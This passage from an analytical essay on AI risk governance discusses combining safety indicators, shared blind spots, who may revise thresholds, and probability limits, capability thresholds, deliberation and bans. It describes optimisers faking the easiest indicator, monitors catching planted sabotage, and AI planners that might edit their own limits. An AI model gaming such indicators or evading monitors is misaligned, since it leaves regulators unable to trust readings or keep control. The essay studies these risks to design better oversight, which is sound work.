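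They want a body whose main job is to evaluate the evaluations, and they accept that existing institutions can't yet do this. The idea is sensible, but such a body would struggle with existential indicators because it could never compare them with the outcome. It could check whether monitors catch deliberately planted faults, or whether an indicator predicts smaller harms, but both checks have the weaknesses described earlier.

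### Several indicators at once

The remaining principle is "metrics pluralism", which means using several measures that constrain each other. In Gasser and colleagues' example of a hiring system, one measure covers the accuracy of its predictions, another its selection rates for different groups, and a third its stability across different sets of applicants.

Several indicators can be much better than one if they miss different policies. If three checks each miss 30% of dangerous policies and their errors are independent, only 2.7% of dangerous policies get past all three (0.3³). But if the checks share a blind spot that covers 10% of dangerous policies, adding more checks with the same blind spot can't bring the joint miss rate below 10%.

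The table gives the joint miss rate when each check still misses 30% overall and its mistakes outside the blind spot are independent.

| Dangerous policies in the shared blind spot | Three checks | Four checks | Ten checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 0.8% | 0.0006% |
| 5% | 6.7% | 5.5% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 11.0% | 10.2% | 10.0% |

With a 10% blind spot, adding a fourth check lowers the miss rate by less than one percentage point, while halving the blind spot lowers it by more than four. A regulator should therefore spend its money on a different kind of check, such as inspecting a model's internal workings as well as its answers. Manheim makes the same point about schools, where testing pupils in more subjects won't reveal who has learned the material if they cheat on every test.

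These rates apply to dangerous policies picked at random. If an optimiser searches through 1,000 of them, even three fully independent checks would let through about 27, and it needs only one.

The regulator also has to decide whether to require every indicator to pass or to average the readings into one score. Suppose three indicators measure hacking ability, unreviewed faults and concentration of compute, each on a danger scale with a limit of 50. A policy that scores 20, 20 and 95 averages 45, so it passes on the average but fails if every indicator has to pass. Averaging also makes cheating easier, because an optimiser can offset its worst reading by faking whichever indicator is easiest to fake.

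Requiring every indicator to pass leads to more false alarms. If each check wrongly fails 10% of safe policies, independently of the others, three checks reject 27% of them and ten reject 65%. For an existential outcome, these extra false alarms are usually acceptable, because one good reading can't make up for a fatal weakness elsewhere.

Averaging makes more sense for repeated measurements of the same thing. If three independent readings each have a standard deviation of 5, their average has a standard deviation of about 2.9. But El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that the most extreme errors in any measure carry through to the average. If two tests put a model's danger at 60 and 62, and a broken one puts it at 0, the average is 41 and the model passes. The median is 60, so the model fails. The median also becomes unreliable if the same fault breaks two of the tests. Majka and El-Mhamdi treat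 the best way to combine measures as an open problem.

A rough measure can be worth adding if it covers something the other measures leave out, since an optimiser will otherwise sacrifice whatever is left unmeasured. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) also recommends combining numbers with qualitative accounts, which could include interviews with the staff who do the work.

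### Who may change a threshold

These methods require someone to revise limits, and anyone who can correct a limit can also weaken it. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the acceptable level of risk through a democratic process, as they do in other dangerous industries. In aviation, for example, the US Federal Aviation Administration limits catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours. No AI regulator sets such a limit, so Campos and colleagues want companies to state their own for now and consult the public about them.

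An honest correction and a concession to pressure can produce the same new number, so the reasons given for the change are often more informative. A regulator might raise a limit because harmless models have started to exceed it, which is a reason about the indicator. If it raises the limit because a rival country is ahead, it is accepting more risk and should say so. Anthropic gave both kinds of reason for its February 2026 revision. Its complaint about ambiguous readings concerned the indicators, while its arguments about competitors and unattainable safeguards concerned the burden of keeping its promises.

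People have more reason to trust a revision if the regulator described the grounds for it before anyone knew which models would benefit. It also helps to record whether each past change tightened or loosened the limit. If the regulator were only correcting random errors, about half of the changes would tighten the limit, and the chance of eight loosenings in a row would be 1 in 256. Such a run wouldn't prove bad faith, since a test can repeatedly become too strict as harmless models improve.

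A good procedure would make limits easier to tighten than to loosen. The regulator could tighten a limit immediately, but would need an independent body's approval, published reasons and a waiting period to loosen one. The old limit would apply in the meantime. Mistakenly strict limits would last longer, but people can recover from a delay much more easily than from a permanent loss of control. Companies could submit evidence but shouldn't have a vote, and an AI planner shouldn't be able to edit its own limits.

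### Whether indicators belong in the objective

There are four main positions on what a governance objective should limit, and each accepts a different weakness.

Campos and colleagues want to start with limits on probability, such as at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure. The great advantage of such a limit is that it applies to the harm itself, including harm by routes that no test covers. Capability thresholds also depend on somebody's estimate of the probability, and writing that estimate down lets others challenge it.

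But nobody knows how to estimate these probabilities well. The concerned and skeptical forecasters differed by a factor of more than 100, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds a lack of stable scientific consensus. Supporters of probability limits should reconsider if independent teams with the same evidence about the same model keep disagreeing this much. If experts become good at forecasting the intermediate steps, so that about ten of every 1,000 steps they rate as 1% likely happen, critics should reconsider too.

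Koessler and colleagues would base most decisions on measured capabilities instead. The large AI companies' frameworks mostly follow this approach, pairing thresholds with safeguards. An inspector can test a capability before it does any harm, and a company knows what it has to do when a model reaches the threshold. The best objection is that the choice of threshold still depends on the uncertain probability.

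Incident records could help settle whether capability limits are well chosen. The limits would look well chosen if serious incidents came mainly from models that were above the thresholds and had inadequate safeguards. The Hugging Face attack is evidence against them, because the agents involved ran on models below OpenAI's highest cybersecurity threshold. Several more cases like it should persuade supporters of the limits that their thresholds are too high or measure the wrong things.

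A third view is that a worrying indicator should lead people to investigate and deliberate, rather than determine the outcome by itself. Gasser and colleagues come closest to this view in calling for a move from "oversight as control to oversight as inquiry", although they don't discuss what to put in an AI planner's objective. An indicator will probably stay informative longer if less depends on it, and people can consider circumstances that no formula includes.

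Keeping an indicator out of the objective doesn't remove the incentive to game it. Suppose a score above 50 triggers an inquiry, and one inquiry in five leads to a delay that costs the company $1 billion. Keeping the score at 50 or below is then worth $200 million on average. An AI planner creates a worse problem because, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed, an optimiser will sacrifice whatever its objective leaves out, so people would have to catch every bad choice themselves.

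OpenAI's record offers some evidence for both deliberation and binding limits. The company paused several times after incidents when no fixed limit required it to, but it also released Astra after disclosing a large fall in monitorability. The case for deliberation would be much stronger if reviews regularly stopped profitable projects before any harm occurred. If reviews nearly always ended in approval, supporters of deliberation should accept binding limits. A regulator could also set binding limits on some indicators and only monitor others. If the limited indicators improved while the others got worse, the regulator would have good reason to suspect gaming.

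The last position is to prohibit the most dangerous developments. Boise State Public Radio reports that some people in the field want regulation against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems autonomously build more powerful ones. To enforce a ban, a regulator has to find out whether somebody did the prohibited thing, but not how dangerous it was. The theorem by Marklund and colleagues also doesn't apply to a rule about actions, because it covers objectives based on outcomes. Under a lexical constraint, the benefits people would lose because of a ban can't justify an unacceptable risk.

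A ban still needs a measurable boundary. It isn't obvious whether a ban on self-improvement should apply when AI leads 26% of a company's AI research, as Anthropic reported for August, or 90%, or only when no person is involved. Inspectors would also have to find secret violations, which could be very profitable if everyone else obeyed.

Supporters of a ban would have reason to relent if monitors reliably caught planted sabotage in heavily automated research and if the people in charge could still explain the work. Opponents would have reason to accept a ban if serious faults kept getting past the safeguards at current levels of automation and if inspectors showed they could find hidden training runs.
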